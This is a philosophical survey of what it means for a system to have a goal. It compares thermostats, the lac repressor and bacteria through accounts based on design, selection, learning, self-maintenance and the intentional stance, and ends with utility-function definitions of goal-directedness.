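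Abel and Ho emphasise that goals combine. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will change their training if they learn that stretching helps. Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. A rat might have one best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue cheese, and another by way of a small pink one. Averaging the two routes could take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones.

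In these terms, a Celsius dial and a Fahrenheit dial can hold the same goal in different forms. But a simple dial is a very poor language for goals, since each position specifies one temperature and positions can't be combined. A programmable thermostat can hold a simple combination, such as "20 °C by day and 16 °C at night". The repressor has nothing comparable. Abel and Ho don't strictly require combination for having a goal, so the simple thermostat may still have one, but the comparison suggests that representing a goal is a matter of degree.

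Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose a scale of a different kind, based on how far ahead a system models. They use the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes self-organising systems as if they were keeping their observations unsurprising. The quantity such a system minimises is

$$F = -\log P(o \mid m) + KL\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o, m)\big]$$

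The first term measures how surprising an observation $o$ is under the system's model $m$. The second term measures how far the system's estimate $Q$ of the world's hidden state $s$ is from the best estimate available. The second term is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprise.

Some systems can only be described as reducing $F$ in the present. Others also model what they would observe if they acted differently, and choose between actions on that basis. A cup of tea cooling to room temperature is the first kind of system, and Beni and Friston say evolution is too. Someone who sips the tea to find out how hot it is and then adds cold milk is the second kind. Beni and Friston attribute a very basic goal-directedness to the cup, but an advanced kind only to systems that can anticipate the consequences of their own actions. They say a single cell may lack this advanced kind.

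The word "model" is easy to misread here, as it was with the good regulator theorem. Beni and Friston warn against taking features of such mathematical descriptions as literal features of the system described. An ability to anticipate is easier to test for than a model, and it connects their scale with Richens and colleagues' result that longer goals require a more accurate model.

The scale is less useful for simple regulators. It puts the thermostat and the repressor at the bottom with the cup of tea, because none of them anticipates anything. Nagel's conditions distinguished a heater that compensates for the weather from an object that merely cools, but the scale does not. A heating controller would rank higher if it learned how slowly a house warms up and started the boiler at five so that the rooms were at 20 °C by seven. That controller acts on a prediction, and it could learn to start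 later if the owner insulated the loft.

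## What would make a goal the system's own?

A heating controller can learn to start the boiler at five so that the rooms are warm by seven, but it still heats the house for somebody else. The manufacturer decided that it should control temperature, the householder chose 20 °C, and the controller does not benefit from a warm house. One might therefore object that even if the controller has a goal, the goal belongs to the people who made it or use it.

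The complaint that a thermostat's goal is not its own combines a point about where the goal came from with a point about who benefits. Someone who takes up running on a doctor's advice has a goal that came from another person, but it is still their own. A patient under anaesthetic benefits from an operation without pursuing any goal. So it isn't obvious that the thermostat's goal would be its own if nobody had given it that goal, or if the thermostat benefited from a warm room.

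Philosophers have tried to explain what makes a goal a system's own by looking at how the system was designed, what natural selection favoured, what the system has learned, and what it must do to keep existing.

### Borrowed purposes

A purpose is extrinsic, or borrowed, if a thing has it only because of someone else's purposes, and intrinsic otherwise. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) traces the view that artefacts have only extrinsic purposes back to Aristotle and Kant. A knife is for cutting because people make and use it to cut things. An organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces through its own activity, and Kant thought that each of its parts was both a means and an end for the others. Nahas argues that cybernetics and much of twentieth-century biology went wrong by modelling organisms on artefacts. On this view, an artefact has a function only because it contributes to some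 agent's goal, so artefacts can't explain what it is to have a goal.

Design explains why the thermostat holds the room at 20 °C rather than 15 °C, and why a broken thermostat has failed at something. But design can't be the source of all purposes. If the thermostat got its purpose from the householder, and the householder's purposes also had to come from someone else, the chain would never end. Capraru similarly argues in *Teleological functional explanations* that anyone who thinks minds are part of nature has to explain human purposes too, though they are easy to take for granted. Design also can't explain the lac repressor, since nobody designed it.

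Having a designer also doesn't prevent a thing from having purposes of its own. In 1978 scientists made human insulin in *E. coli* by attaching synthetic insulin genes to the bacterium's gene for β-galactosidase. The insulin was for people with diabetes, and the bacteria gained nothing by making it. But if ordinary *E. coli* cells have purposes of their own, the engineered cells presumably did too. So the fact that a thermostat has a designer isn't enough to show that it lacks purposes of its own. We also need to know what an ordinary bacterium has that a thermostat lacks.

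### What selection favoured

Larry Wright proposed a formula in 1973 that covers both designed and evolved functions. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. For example, the lac repressor blocks the lac genes when there is no lactose, and today's bacteria have the repressor because it did this for their ancestors. The formula refers only to past causes, so it doesn't require a future event to cause a present one.

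Wright gave a separate but similar formula for goals. A system does something for the sake of a goal if the action tends to bring the goal about and the system does it because the action has that tendency. A thermostat meets both conditions, since turning on the heater tends to warm the room, and someone wired the thermostat to turn it on in the cold for that reason. So Wright's formula doesn't distinguish borrowed goals from a system's own.

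The formula for functions also counts some accidental effects as functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose but passes out from the gas before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, yet nobody would say that knocking him out is its function.

Most later versions exclude such cases by requiring natural selection or something like it. On the selected-effects account, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. This gives the repressor a function without appealing to anyone's intentions. Because selection favoured repressors that release the genes when lactose is present, the account also explains why a mutant repressor that can't respond to the inducer is defective.

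One difficulty is deciding how far back in a trait's history to look. Capraru points out that ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, but flight is no longer the wings' function. Functions can disappear much faster in bacteria. Dekel and Alon's cultures grown without lactose lost their lac proteins within about 500 generations.

New traits pose the opposite difficulty. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, imagine a mutation that allows a bacterium to digest a new kind of sugar. The trait helps the bacterium at once, but selection hasn't yet favoured it, so on the selected-effects account it has no function. Something similar happened in experiments in the 1970s, when *E. coli* strains without a working β-galactosidase gene regained the ability to grow on lactose through mutations in another enzyme's gene.

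Dong and Piccinini prefer a goal-contribution account, on which a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. On this account, the new enzyme has a function as soon as it starts feeding the cell. The word "regular" rules out lucky accidents, such as a headache that sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office.

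For bacteria, the two sides may disagree about only a single generation. Capraru's theory is historical, but it requires only that earlier versions of a trait helped the organisms that had them, and that this partly explains why the present one exists. It doesn't require selection across a population. The first mutant's enzyme would therefore have no function, but its daughters' enzymes would, because the daughters exist partly thanks to their mother's ability to digest lactose.

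These accounts of function don't explain what it is to have a goal. The goal-contribution account defines functions in terms of goals, so it can't use functions to explain what goals are. The selected-effects account avoids that circle, but a thing can keep a selected function without tending towards anything. A mutant repressor that can't bind DNA still has the function of blocking the genes, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although most never do.

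Capraru keeps the two ideas apart by using "homestate" for an outcome that a system tends to reach by adjusting to circumstances, like a pigeon's return to its loft after a storm blows it off course. Capraru avoids calling homestates goals because adjustment alone doesn't seem enough to make anything purposive. But one could combine the two ideas by defining an evolved goal as an outcome that a system adjusts towards, where selection favoured the adjustment because it led to that outcome. A bacterium swimming towards food would have such a goal. The repressor by itself would have only a function, since it is just one part of the cell's adjustment to lactose.

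### Who did the wiring?

When selection explains why a bacterium responds to lactose, the explanation is about the bacterium's ancestors. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought this made an important difference. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished two kinds of cause, which he illustrated with the bimetallic strip in a thermostat. The triggering cause is that the room cooled and the strip bent, which explains why the heater came on at that moment. The structuring cause is that someone connected the strip to a heater, which explains why its bending turns on the heater rather than, say, ringing a bell.

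An electrician connects a thermostat's metal strip to the heater because the strip's bend indicates the temperature. This fact affects the wiring only through the electrician's knowledge of it. If someone had connected the strip to the heater by mistake, the heater would come on in the same way.

Learning can connect an internal state to behaviour without anyone wiring the connection. Suppose that pressing a lever gives a rat food only when a light is on. At first, the brain state that occurs when the light is on has no effect on pressing. With training, it comes to cause pressing because it indicates the condition in which pressing has brought food. The rat's own experience is the structuring cause of this connection. Dretske concluded that what the brain state indicates helps to explain the rat's behaviour, in a way that what the strip indicates does not help to explain the thermostat's.

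Inborn responses are more like the thermostat's. An electrician wired the thermostat, and natural selection produced the repressor's link between the inducer and the lac genes, because that link helped earlier bacteria. Nothing that happens to an individual cell can connect the inducer to a different set of genes.

An *E. coli* cell's past can still affect how it responds, as it does in cells that stay switched on in low concentrations of TMG. But staying on doesn't benefit these cells, so their memory involves nothing like reward and doesn't meet Dretske's condition.

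Dretske's view captures why a goal acquired through experience seems more like one's own than a factory setting does, but learning may not be enough to make a goal one's own. A habit is learned too, and a rat with a strong habit may go on pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Learning also needs something to count as success. Food rewards a hungry rat because of preferences the rat inherited. The heating controller's designers decided that a warm room at seven would count as success. Its experience explains why it starts the boiler at five, but not why it heats the house at all. So learning can make the means a system's own even when the end came from inheritance or a designer.

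### What a system must do to keep existing

A bacterium has to take in food and replace its worn-out parts, or it will die. According to the remaining answer, this need makes some outcomes successes and others failures for the bacterium itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.

Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) explain in *Biological regulation* that the relevant kind of dependence is more than feedback. They call something a "constraint" if it controls a process, as an enzyme controls the rate of a reaction. A feedback loop may need only one constraint, which could exist without the loop. A thermostat's strip, for example, would exist even if nobody had connected the heater. In a closure of constraints, by contrast, several constraints depend on one another for their existence. A cell's enzymes make the materials for its membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes together, and the cell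 keeps rebuilding both.

An account based on self-maintenance gives parts a function without appealing to history. Dong and Piccinini explain that, on this account, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping keeps the body going and the body keeps the heart going. They regard the account as largely compatible with their own, since maintaining oneself is much the same as surviving and developing.

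*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) uses similar ideas to propose three conditions for being an agent: individuality, asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system itself determines what belongs to it, rather than an observer. People decide, for example, whether the desk lamp is part of a workplace. If every system depended on an observer, the observer, also a system, would need another observer, and so on, the same regress that borrowed purposes led to. A cell avoids this regress by producing the membrane and the chemical network that separate it from its surroundings.

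Asymmetry means that the system is an active source of its interactions. Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy as the test because of gliding birds, which also caused trouble for Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's classification. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it follow nearly the same path. What matters instead is whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. If $S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ the state of its environment, then

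$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

The first two equations are symmetric, since each side affects the other under a set of conditions $Q$. The third adds an asymmetry, because the agent changes a condition $p$ in $Q$ during some interval $T$. The diver's leg muscles change the condition from contact with solid ground to free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down.

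Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm of its own. For simple systems, Barandiaran and colleagues treat norms and goals as the same thing. Their examples show why all three conditions are necessary. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person who has it but serves no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standards, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards food, guided by its own metabolism, meets all three conditions.

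Their full definition starts from a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the others. The network is an agent if it also adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of those processes. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it keeps working however cold the room gets.

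### A chemical version

Something has to explain how a self-maintaining system could arise if no earlier organism made it. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, by Evo Busseniers, Tomas Veloz and Francis Heylighen, offers a mathematical answer. A set of chemicals is closed if the reactions among them produce nothing outside the set. To define self-maintenance, let $x$ list the amounts of the chemicals, let $v$ list how many times each reaction happens, and let the matrix $M$ record how much of each chemical each reaction adds or removes. The new amounts are

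$$x' = x + Mv$$

The set is self-maintaining if all its reactions can happen, in some proportion, without leaving less of any chemical than before. A set with only two reactions, one turning two molecules of A into one of B and the other turning one B back into one A, fails this test because each round trip loses an A.

A simple network that passes has a food chemical F that arrives from outside, a chemical C that turns F into more C, and a steady decay of C:

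$$\varnothing \to F, \qquad F + C \to 2C, \qquad C \to \varnothing$$

If each reaction happens once, the amounts of F and C are the same as before. Suppose that 10 units of F arrive every minute, that a tenth of the C decays every minute, and that C forms at a rate of 0.01 × F × C. The mixture settles at 10 units of F and 100 of C. If someone removes half the C, unused F builds up, which speeds up the production of C until there are 100 units again. But if someone removes all of it, C never comes back, however much F there is, because C forms only when some C is already present.

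A mixture of chemicals can settle into a self-maintaining set on its own. Reactions add new chemicals until they can produce nothing new, and chemicals that are used up and not replaced disappear. Busseniers and colleagues suggest treating a chemical's continued presence as its goal, the reactions that use it up as disturbances, and the reactions that produce it as actions. They also expect the parts of a goal-directed system to work together.

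"Goal" still seems too strong a word for what C does. The network doesn't even keep the amount of C at 100, since halving the supply of F would halve that amount. But the example does explain how a process can depend on its own continuation without anyone having designed it to.

### Two classifications of the lac operon

For Bich and colleagues, a network like this one has only dynamic stability, because the whole network responds to a disturbance and no part specialises in handling it. They reserve "regulation" for systems with a specialised subsystem that meets five requirements. The organism must make the subsystem. The subsystem must be able to operate independently of the processes it controls. It must become active because of a specific change in conditions, not because of a change in its own amount. It must switch the organism from one way of running its metabolism to another. The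 new way must let the organism cope with the new conditions.

They check the lac operon against this list, and it passes. The cell makes the repressor, in a low and stable number of copies (about four, according to the study they cite). Whether lactose and glucose are present determines what the regulatory proteins do. The cell shifts from living on glucose to living on lactose, which lets it feed. The independence is incomplete, because doubling the number of repressors would roughly halve the leak from the genes. But the requirement is about whether the cell uses the number of repressors as a signal, and it doesn't.

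On this view, the operon does not need a set point. Bich and colleagues use "homeostasis" for keeping a variable constant, but say that regulation usually produces a change. If the goal is the cell's survival, switching between foods can serve that goal better than holding the amount of any one food steady.

In *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006) hold that cognition begins with coordinating sensation and movement. Their example of minimal cognition is chemotaxis, in which a cell moves towards or away from a chemical. They contrast this with the lac operon's response, which they class as metabolic adaptation because it only changes which reactions make up the cell's metabolism.

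An *E. coli* cell swims in runs of up to a few seconds, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that leave it pointing in a new direction. It is too small to compare chemical concentrations at its two ends effectively, so it compares the present with the recent past. Its receptors respond to a chemical within milliseconds, while a slower change to the receptors records the conditions of a few seconds ago. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs last longer. If the concentration stays the same, at whatever level, tumbling returns to its usual rate. Van Duijn and colleagues note that researchers describe this as integral feedback control, the method that lets a thermostat reach its set point exactly. The bacterium's regulator is therefore rather like a good thermostat, except that it helps to feed the cell that built it.

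Bich and colleagues count both the operon and chemotaxis as regulation, but they too connect agency with cases like chemotaxis, where the cell regulates how it interacts with its surroundings. The lac operon is hard to exclude on that basis, because making more permease also changes how the cell interacts with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues cite an even simpler example from other researchers, a cell that adjusts the flow of ions through its membrane. If that counts as action, so does making permease, though it is slow.

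A deeper disagreement is whether regulation can come from a specialised subsystem. Barandiaran and colleagues say in a note that an agent's regulation must come from the system as a whole. A subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever the agent's state, acts on the agent like an external constraint. The repressor seems to be such a subsystem, since it responds to IPTG even when this slows the cell's growth. Yet Bich and colleagues think regulation requires a subsystem with some independence. The same problem arises for chemotaxis, whose machinery works independently of metabolism in the standard account. Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use.

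The cell's response to glucose suggests a way to reconcile the two views. The repressor's activity doesn't depend on the state of the cell, but the cyclic AMP signal does, so the combined response depends on how much the cell needs lactose.

### Whose mistake is it?

If a goal belongs to a system, the system should be able to make mistakes in pursuing it. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) puts mistakes at the centre of its account of goal-directedness. For example, blood should clot only when there is an injury, but it can clot too early, too late or too much. The platelets that start a clot respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injury normally exposes, and cannot detect the injury itself.

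Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker. A marker is distinct from what it indicates, so either can occur without the other, which makes mistakes and mimicry possible. Allolactose works like a marker for lactose, and IPTG like a mimic. Hill and colleagues also separate being goal-directed from having a goal. They want to describe goal-directed activity before deciding whether beliefs, desires or anything similar explains it. On their approach, blood clotting can be goal-directed even if nothing in the blood represents the goal.

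A lit match under a thermostat's sensor can also cause an error, which leaves the householder cold but doesn't affect the thermostat. IPTG, however, slows the growth of the bacterium itself. This is probably the clearest sense in which a mistake about lactose is the bacterium's own.

### Copies without a history

Accounts that base goals on selection or learning have the strange consequence that an exact copy of a system could lack the original's goals. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. Suppose it copies an *E. coli* cell instead. The copy makes β-galactosidase when it meets lactose, swims towards food and repairs itself. But it has no ancestors, so on a selection account its repressor has no function and the cell has no goals. Likewise, an accidental copy of a trained rat would press the lever at the right times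 without having learned anything.

Capraru accepts this consequence for functions, following the philosopher Karen Neander. That seems reasonable if a function is meant to explain why a part exists, because the copy's repressor exists by chance. The consequence is much less plausible for goals, because anyone predicting where the copied bacterium would swim, or what would kill it, would treat it exactly like the original. The self-maintenance account gives the right result here, since the copy has to feed and repair itself from its first moment.

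### Goals that harm their bearer

The self-maintenance account has more trouble with behaviour that destroys the individual. Some strains of *E. coli* make toxins called colicins, which kill competing bacteria, and a cell usually bursts when it releases them. Selection can explain this, because the cell's surviving relatives carry the same genes, but the cell doesn't need to burst to keep existing.

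Capraru raises a similar objection with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which changes the behaviour of infected mice. The change doesn't help the mouse, or the mouse and its parasite together, to survive, yet it plainly has the function of spreading the parasite. Sperm and eggs are another difficult case, since they contribute to a new organism and not to the survival of the one that made them.

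One reply is to look for a larger system. Hill and colleagues mention that self-sacrifice may help a colony survive. This reply works well for bees, but a population of bacteria is much more loosely connected, and its members can mostly live without one another.

Another reply is that an organism may maintain more than its body. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that habits maintain themselves, since acting on a habit strengthens it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that a whole web of interdependent habits can form an identity with its own norms. A smoker's evening cigarette could then serve the smoker's way of life while damaging the smoker's lungs. This is plausible for people, but bodily survival then no longer determines a system's goals, so the account needs another way to decide which self-maintaining pattern matters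 when several conflict. The reply also doesn't help with a cell that bursts to release a toxin, because the cell has no web of habits.

### Flames, storms and machines

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Its chemistry is far more complicated than the F and C network's, but it depends on itself in the same way, since without a flame nothing lights the wax. A hurricane sustains itself in a comparable way. If self-maintenance were enough for having a goal, a burning candle would have one. *A Matter of Time* makes this objection to treating stability as a sign of agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably for different reasons.

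Barandiaran and Rama reply that vortices and similar structures are relatively simple, whereas organisms produce their own parts and actively separate themselves from their surroundings. A candle flame, for example, doesn't make its own wick. Bich and colleagues' requirements also exclude the flame, because it has no subsystem that detects a change in conditions and switches the flame to another way of burning.

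These replies succeed, but only by making regulation part of the account. It is natural to call feeding the bacterium's own goal because the bacterium both depends on its own activity and regulates it. A flame depends on its activity but doesn't regulate it, while a thermostat regulates temperature but doesn't depend on the result. Self-maintenance explains why the outcome matters to the system, and regulation explains why its behaviour counts as directed at that outcome.

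This combination doesn't require the system to be alive or to have evolved. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their conditions don't mention being alive, and argues that this approach can be used to show that some systems made of people and machines are agents. *A Matter of Time* treats internally grounded purpose as one sign among several, not a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

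An unattended weather station on a mountain might run on a solar-charged battery that stops working if it gets too cold. A thermostat uses some of the battery's power to keep the battery warm. If the thermostat fails, the battery freezes and the thermostat loses its power. Unlike the one in the house, this thermostat depends on the result of its own regulation. The station may even meet the wording of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because the heating and the battery's reactions depend on each other and the thermostat helps to maintain both.

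But the station can't make or repair its battery, panel or thermostat, so it has no closure of constraints. It is somewhere between a household thermostat and a bacterium. If it could also build replacement parts from materials around it, engineers having made the first one would be a poor reason to deny that it had goals of its own. The insulin-producing bacteria show that a system can serve both its makers and itself.

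| Source of the goal | Thermostat | Lac repressor | Whole bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A borrowed purpose, from its makers and users | None, because nobody designed it | None, unless someone has engineered the cell |
| Selection | None, because people chose its design | A function, but not by itself a goal | Yes, for outcomes such as reaching food, if selection favoured adjusting towards them |
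| Learning | None, because an electrician did the wiring | None, because the cell inherited the link | None for its responses to lactose, which are inborn |
| Self-maintenance | None, because a cold room doesn't threaten it | A contribution to the cell's goal, but no goal of its own | Yes: staying alive, with using lactose as one of the means |

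## Is a goal a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Accounts based on design, selection, learning or self-maintenance make a system's goals depend on facts about the system or its past. Supporters of another tradition ask what people gain by describing a system as having a goal, and some of them think that a system has one if that description works well enough.

### McCarthy's thermostat and Searle's reply

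In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy held that people are sometimes right to say that a machine has beliefs, intentions and wants, if they do so conservatively, and that sometimes they have no other way to express what they know about the machine's state. On his account, even a thermostat has beliefs and a goal. As *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a programmer's commentary, explains, it can believe only that the room is too hot, too cold or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK.

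*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* treats describing a machine as having goals as legitimate when the description conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, repair or improve the machine. McCarthy's practical reasons for using such descriptions mostly concern complicated programs. Someone who has all of a program's code usually can't observe its present state, and simulating the program along with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow.

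Neither problem arises with a thermostat, so talk of its beliefs is easy to check but rarely needed. Such talk can still be useful. The instructions for one electric blanket told owners not to put its control on a radiator, because the control would "think" the whole room was hot and leave the bed too cold. An owner who understands that explanation can also predict what will happen if the control is next to a lamp.

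The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which introduced his Chinese room argument. He said the study of the mind takes as given, among other facts, that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives thermostats beliefs must be false. He argued that beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, and that a piece of metal on a wall can't have beliefs of any of these kinds. He thought that people who say an automatic door "knows" when to open are extending their own purposes to their tools. In a later passage, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs McCarthy's thermostat had. McCarthy gave him the list of three, and Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

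Searle's reply is more convincing about beliefs than about goals. Saying that a thermostat has a goal in a minimal sense doesn't imply that it can be anxious about the temperature. Searle is probably right that nobody would call a thermostat a believer without having met people first, but that only explains where the word came from. The thermostat and the person may still have something relevant in common.

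### Dennett's richer thermostats

*True Believers* (Dennett 1981) contrasts two views of belief. On the realist view, whether someone has a belief is like whether they have a virus, an internal matter that an observer can guess at. On the interpretationist view, it is more like whether they have style or talent. Dennett accepted part of each, holding that beliefs are objective but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can detect them. Taking this stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternatives are the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts that a thing will do what it is designed to do.

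A system is a candidate for beliefs only if the intentional stance helps to predict its behaviour. Dennett pointed out that one could say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone could already predict that.

Dennett began with a thermostat that can believe the room is too cold or too hot, believe the boiler is on or off, and want the room to be warmer. This seems to credit it with too much, because it has no concept of a room or a boiler. So he removed the meanings, leaving only a belief that some A is too F and a rule to do K when it is. With a different sensor and output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the mechanism makes F mean "cold".

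Dennett then added connections between the thermostat and the world. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the draught-proofing. Each addition makes the control system harder to reuse for a water tank, because more of its states fit together only if they are about heat and this particular house. Eventually only one interpretation of those states is practical. Dennett held that there is no magic moment at which the device starts to represent the world. A simple thermostat does so minimally, and a richer one does so to a greater degree.

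By the same reasoning, the lac repressor is similar to the simple thermostat. It can just as well control a gene unrelated to sugar, so not much about the repressor itself makes its state mean "lactose".

The sequence of thermostats shows how meaning could become more definite without a new ingredient at any step, but it doesn't show that the simple thermostat already has beliefs to a small degree. Adding grains of sand one at a time eventually produces a heap, with no single grain making the difference, but one grain is not a small heap. Searle could accept every step and still deny that the first device has any beliefs, although he would then have to say whether the last one does, and why.

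### Why the patterns might be real

The intentional stance is a useful way of predicting behavior, but Dennett denied that the beliefs and goals it attributes are just convenient fictions. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders shares, they can predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of the vocal cords. But if they used only physics, they would miss the fact that countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

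A thermostat supports a modest version of this argument. Thermostats built with a bimetallic strip, a mercury switch or a microchip can all hold a room at 20 °C, each through many different sequences of heating. A Martian who predicted the motion of every molecule in one house might not notice that replacing the strip with the chip would make almost no difference to the room's temperature. That fact does not depend on anyone's interests, though someone who never thought about regulation might never look for it.

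The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a stricter standard, which he calls a unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The explanation that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it meets the condition because it unifies them. An individual thermostat seems to fail the condition because one mechanical explanation, that the strip bends and closes the contact, already covers every case in which the heater comes on.

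The repressor fails for the same reason. The result is different if we want to explain how *E. coli* handles sugars in general. The bacterium also makes the enzymes for using arabinose when arabinose is present, but through a protein that actively switches the genes on. The description "it makes the enzymes for a sugar when there is some to digest" covers both systems, and no single molecular mechanism does. So a goal description may help explain the cell's behavior even if it adds nothing to an explanation of the repressor.

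### Two tests from biology

Levin and Resnik apply a similar idea to laboratory practice. They hold that a system has a goal whenever experimenters can predict and control it well using goal-based tools, such as control theory or behavioural training. Observation alone can't establish this, because complicated behaviour may have nothing to do with problem-solving. Experimenters have to disturb the system and see what it can do.

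One sign Levin and Resnik look for is a large, organised result from a small intervention. In one example, a stimulus during the first 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over the following year and a half, without the experimenters having to direct each cell. In another, flatworms lost their heads after exposure to barium, then grew new heads that could tolerate it by changing the activity of a handful of genes. Levin and Resnik accept that every such case has a chemical explanation. But they argue that finding the explanation afterwards is easier than making the discovery, and that treating cells as problem-solvers has led to discoveries that a purely chemical approach had not.

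Fruitfulness is weaker evidence than efficient control, because an idea can lead to discoveries without being true. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen while believing in phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Efficient control tests a more specific claim, but a small input can also have a large effect without suggesting a goal. A pinch of IPTG makes a culture of bacteria produce a great deal of enzyme, and a light switch can light a stadium. The thermostat's dial is different because the householder does not have to touch it again when the weather changes. How much later correction the system takes over matters more than how small the initial input was.

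Levin and Resnik describe the detection of agency as fallible, empirical and dependent on the observer. Some of that dependence affects only what an observer can discover. An observer without a thermometer might never discover that a room has a thermostat, but the thermostat would still counteract a cold draught. They also concede that simple regulation, such as homeostasis, may be best explained by what each part causes, without mentioning agency. On their view, therefore, a thermostat is an agent, but calling it one may add nothing to an explanation of how it works.

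Bourrat and Barron separate two questions that this approach combines. They first ask whether a system maintains itself and reproduces in its normal surroundings, which only makes it a candidate for having goals. They then ask whether an explanation that mentions goals is useful, and the answers can differ. A heart fails the first test, but "the heart is for pumping blood" usefully summarizes a much longer explanation involving fluid dynamics, muscle chemistry and nerves. A bacterium passes, but how it regulates its genes can be explained in purely mechanical terms.

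Someone who says that the repressor is "trying" to save resources is therefore using shorthand about something that has no goals of its own. Bourrat and Barron don't object to such shorthand if it helps, as when thinking of a structure as an adaptation suggests hypotheses to test. But it can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid how much the workers control her.

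Even the test for candidates depends partly on a choice about what counts as a thing's normal surroundings. Some stretches of DNA, called retrotransposons, copy themselves around the genome. Those that encode the necessary enzymes pass the test inside a cell. Others need enzymes that the first kind make, so they pass only where those enzymes are present. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of surroundings is to some degree arbitrary, but once someone has made it, whether the thing survives and reproduces there is a factual question. Their proposal excludes thermostats, so for artefacts only the question about usefulness remains.

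### Any behaviour maximises something

Economists and AI researchers often describe a goal as a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities. One possible definition is that a system has a goal if it behaves this way.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah explained in 2018 why this fails as a test. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the observation before him. Take any system at all and let $h$ be a complete history of what happens to it and what it does. Define

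$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one the system would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function that assigns its maximum value of 1 to whatever a system does can describe any behaviour, including that of a thermostat, a heater stuck on or a robot that only twitches. The existence of such a function is therefore not evidence that the system has goals. Arbital's *Expected utility agent* warns against a related mistake, which is to conclude that a system is something because it can be viewed that way. A rational agent can be viewed as maximising expected utility even if nothing inside it calculates a utility.

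*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* addresses this problem by defining a system as goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility. "Best" could mean quickest, as when someone predicts a chess program by asking what move would help it win instead of working through its code by hand. It could also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot only has to print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every movement and found that twitching scored highest would be much longer and no more accurate.

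Whether it helps to describe a thermostat as having a goal depends on what we want to predict. A goal adds nothing to predictions about the heater, because "on below 20 °C, off above" is already about as short as a description can be. A goal does help us predict the room's temperature. A mechanical prediction requires knowing the insulation, the heater's power, the sensor's delay and the weather. If we assume the goal is to keep the room at the temperature set on the dial, we only need to know that setting, and our prediction is nearly as accurate unless the heater is too weak or someone holds a match under the sensor. For the lac repressor, the mechanical description "the genes are free when an inducer has bound" is just as short as the goal description "the cell makes the enzyme when there is lactose", and it also correctly predicts that IPTG, an inducer other than lactose, will free the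 genes.

Shah replied that the repair depends too much on who is predicting. Many people without technical knowledge find it easiest to think of a laptop as wanting things, but that gives them no reason to fear it will take over the world. The objection works against "quickest" but less well against "shortest", because the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The length does vary with the programming language, but only up to a fixed constant. For something as simple as a thermostat, that constant could be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.

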